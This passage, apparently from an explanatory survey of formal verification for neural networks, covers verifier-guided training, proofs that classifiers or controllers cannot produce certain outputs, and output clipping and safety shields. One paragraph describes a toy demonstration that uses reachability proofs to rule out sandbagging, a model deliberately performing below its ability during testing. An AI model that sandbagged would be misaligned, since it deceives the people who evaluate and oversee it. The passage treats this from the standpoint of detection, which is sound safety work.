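The new method was faster on every task, but it clearly certified more states only on the last two. It certified slightly fewer for the pole on a cart, probably because boxes don't fit the curved boundary of the violations well.

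Clement and colleagues also tried random states as the source of violations. For the robot arm, 5,000 rounds of training with random states never produced a network that passed the exact check, while training with the boxes produced one after about 2,100 rounds. But they counted rounds, not computing time, so their comparison leaves out the time spent finding the boxes. The experiments compare ways of finding training examples rather than proof with testing, because every method relied on the verifier in the end.

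Simply retraining a network until a verifier accepts it may not work. The programmer gelisam built two small demonstrations with interval arithmetic, and reports in *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (2026) that it didn't, and that the training algorithm needed changes. One demonstration uses an unreachability proof to rule out a form of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during testing. If the verifier proves that the model can't give the right answer to a certain sum in any context, the model has no hidden ability to answer every sum correctly in some untested context. These are toy networks, and gelisam adds that attention layers made the ranges too wide to be useful.

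### Required outputs that turned out to be lost

All of these studies look for forbidden behaviour, mostly in small controllers. Proofs that a network cannot produce an output it needs are much rarer, and the clearest examples come from the output layer. Grivas and colleagues trained classifiers to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes from a set of 8,921. One test note had seven codes, and a classifier with 50 features could not assign exactly those seven to any note.

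Ordinary testing would have shown that the classifier got this note wrong, but classifiers with thousands of labels often miss a few. The proof adds that better training of the earlier layers can't help as long as the output layer stays the same. The fault is also easy to avoid. With more than 200 features, the output layer could produce every combination in the test data. (The solver ignored regions with a radius below 10⁻⁸, so a few of the combinations it rejected may be possible in exact arithmetic.)

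Grivas and colleagues' own repair is the output layer that allows every combination of up to k labels. It adds 2k + 1 features, whose fixed weights are calculated from sines and cosines. No note in the data has more than 80 codes, so the repair needs 161 extra features. Computing these features requires 80,500 more weights in the preceding layer, which designers can offset by removing about ten ordinary features. Some combinations are possible only in a tiny region of feature space, which may make them hard for the network to produce. Adding ordinary trainable features enlarges these regions.

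Researchers have also checked required behaviour in Aurora, a network with 30 inputs and 48 ReLUs that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. When conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate. A single witness can show that Aurora is able to do this, but not that it must. In the 2021 paper on whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues asked whether Aurora could go several steps under excellent conditions without raising the rate. The verifier proved within seconds that it could not do so for two steps in a row, so Aurora will keep raising the rate while conditions stay excellent. The matching proof for lowering the rate under poor conditions needed five steps and took about four and a half hours.

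The same paper shows that equally successful networks can have different faults. Several copies of Aurora earned similar rewards in training, but some failed to lower their sending rate in certain cases of heavy data loss. Some of these copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of data sent to data received was at least twice the lowest, while for others the failure depended on whether the ratio exceeded a fixed limit.

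There is reasonable evidence that, in small networks, verifiers find faults that ordinary tests miss, but little of it concerns required outputs. None of these studies compares how many faults testers and a verifier find in the same computing time.

### Clipping outputs and overriding actions

When retraining doesn't remove a forbidden output, engineers can block it outside the network, as masking does for a token. The simplest way is to clip the output. If a program replaces y in the repaired example with the smaller of y and 1.1, "y at least 1.2" becomes impossible for any weights and any input. The witness x = 0.45 still gives y = 0.95, so the required pattern remains reachable. The clipped output equals 1.1 − ReLU(1.1 − y), so a ReLU can do the clipping, and a verifier can then check the clipped network like any other.

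Clipping makes all inputs with |x| of at least 0.6 give the same y, and the network can no longer produce an output above 1.1, even if one is required. Clipping also can only enforce limits that are the same for every input. A fixed limit on acceleration would not be suitable for highway driving, because accelerating is fine on an open road but dangerous close to another car.

A *shield* can make this distinction. It is a program that checks each action against the current state and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Prebet and colleagues tried two kinds of shield on their first network, using the rules from KeYmaera X. One replaces any forbidden action with braking. The other chooses the allowed action that the network rates highest. In 1,000 tests with the car in front braking, both shields reduced the crash rate from 99.6% to zero and roughly tripled the average reward. The second interfered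 less because it sometimes let the car hold its speed, which the first never did.

A shield's guarantee depends on its rules, its sensors and its model of how the car moves. The highway shields also had to start from a state in which braking could still prevent a crash. Prebet and colleagues had to loosen one check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds that the specification did not allow, which would have switched the shield off. A real car could encounter conditions that the model excludes, such as ice that reduces braking below b.

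A shield may also replace many of the original controller's actions. Clement and colleagues tested one in a simulation of a model racing car with randomly placed obstacles. The original controller crashed in all five runs. The backup controller, which the shield uses to replace unsafe actions, crashed in four of five when it drove alone. With the shield, the car never crashed, but the shield overrode 58% of the original controller's actions on average. The shield could also brake in an emergency, so the certificate may not explain all of the improvement. Five runs without a crash are also too few to rule out even a 45% crash rate at the 95% confidence level.

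Overrides can also restore a required output. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (2020) considers a traffic controller that might settle on a low sending rate and never try a higher one. An override rule can make it try, because a simple program can tell when the rate has stayed the same for too long. No such rule can restore a lost "stop sign" class, because the rule would need its own way of recognising a stop sign.
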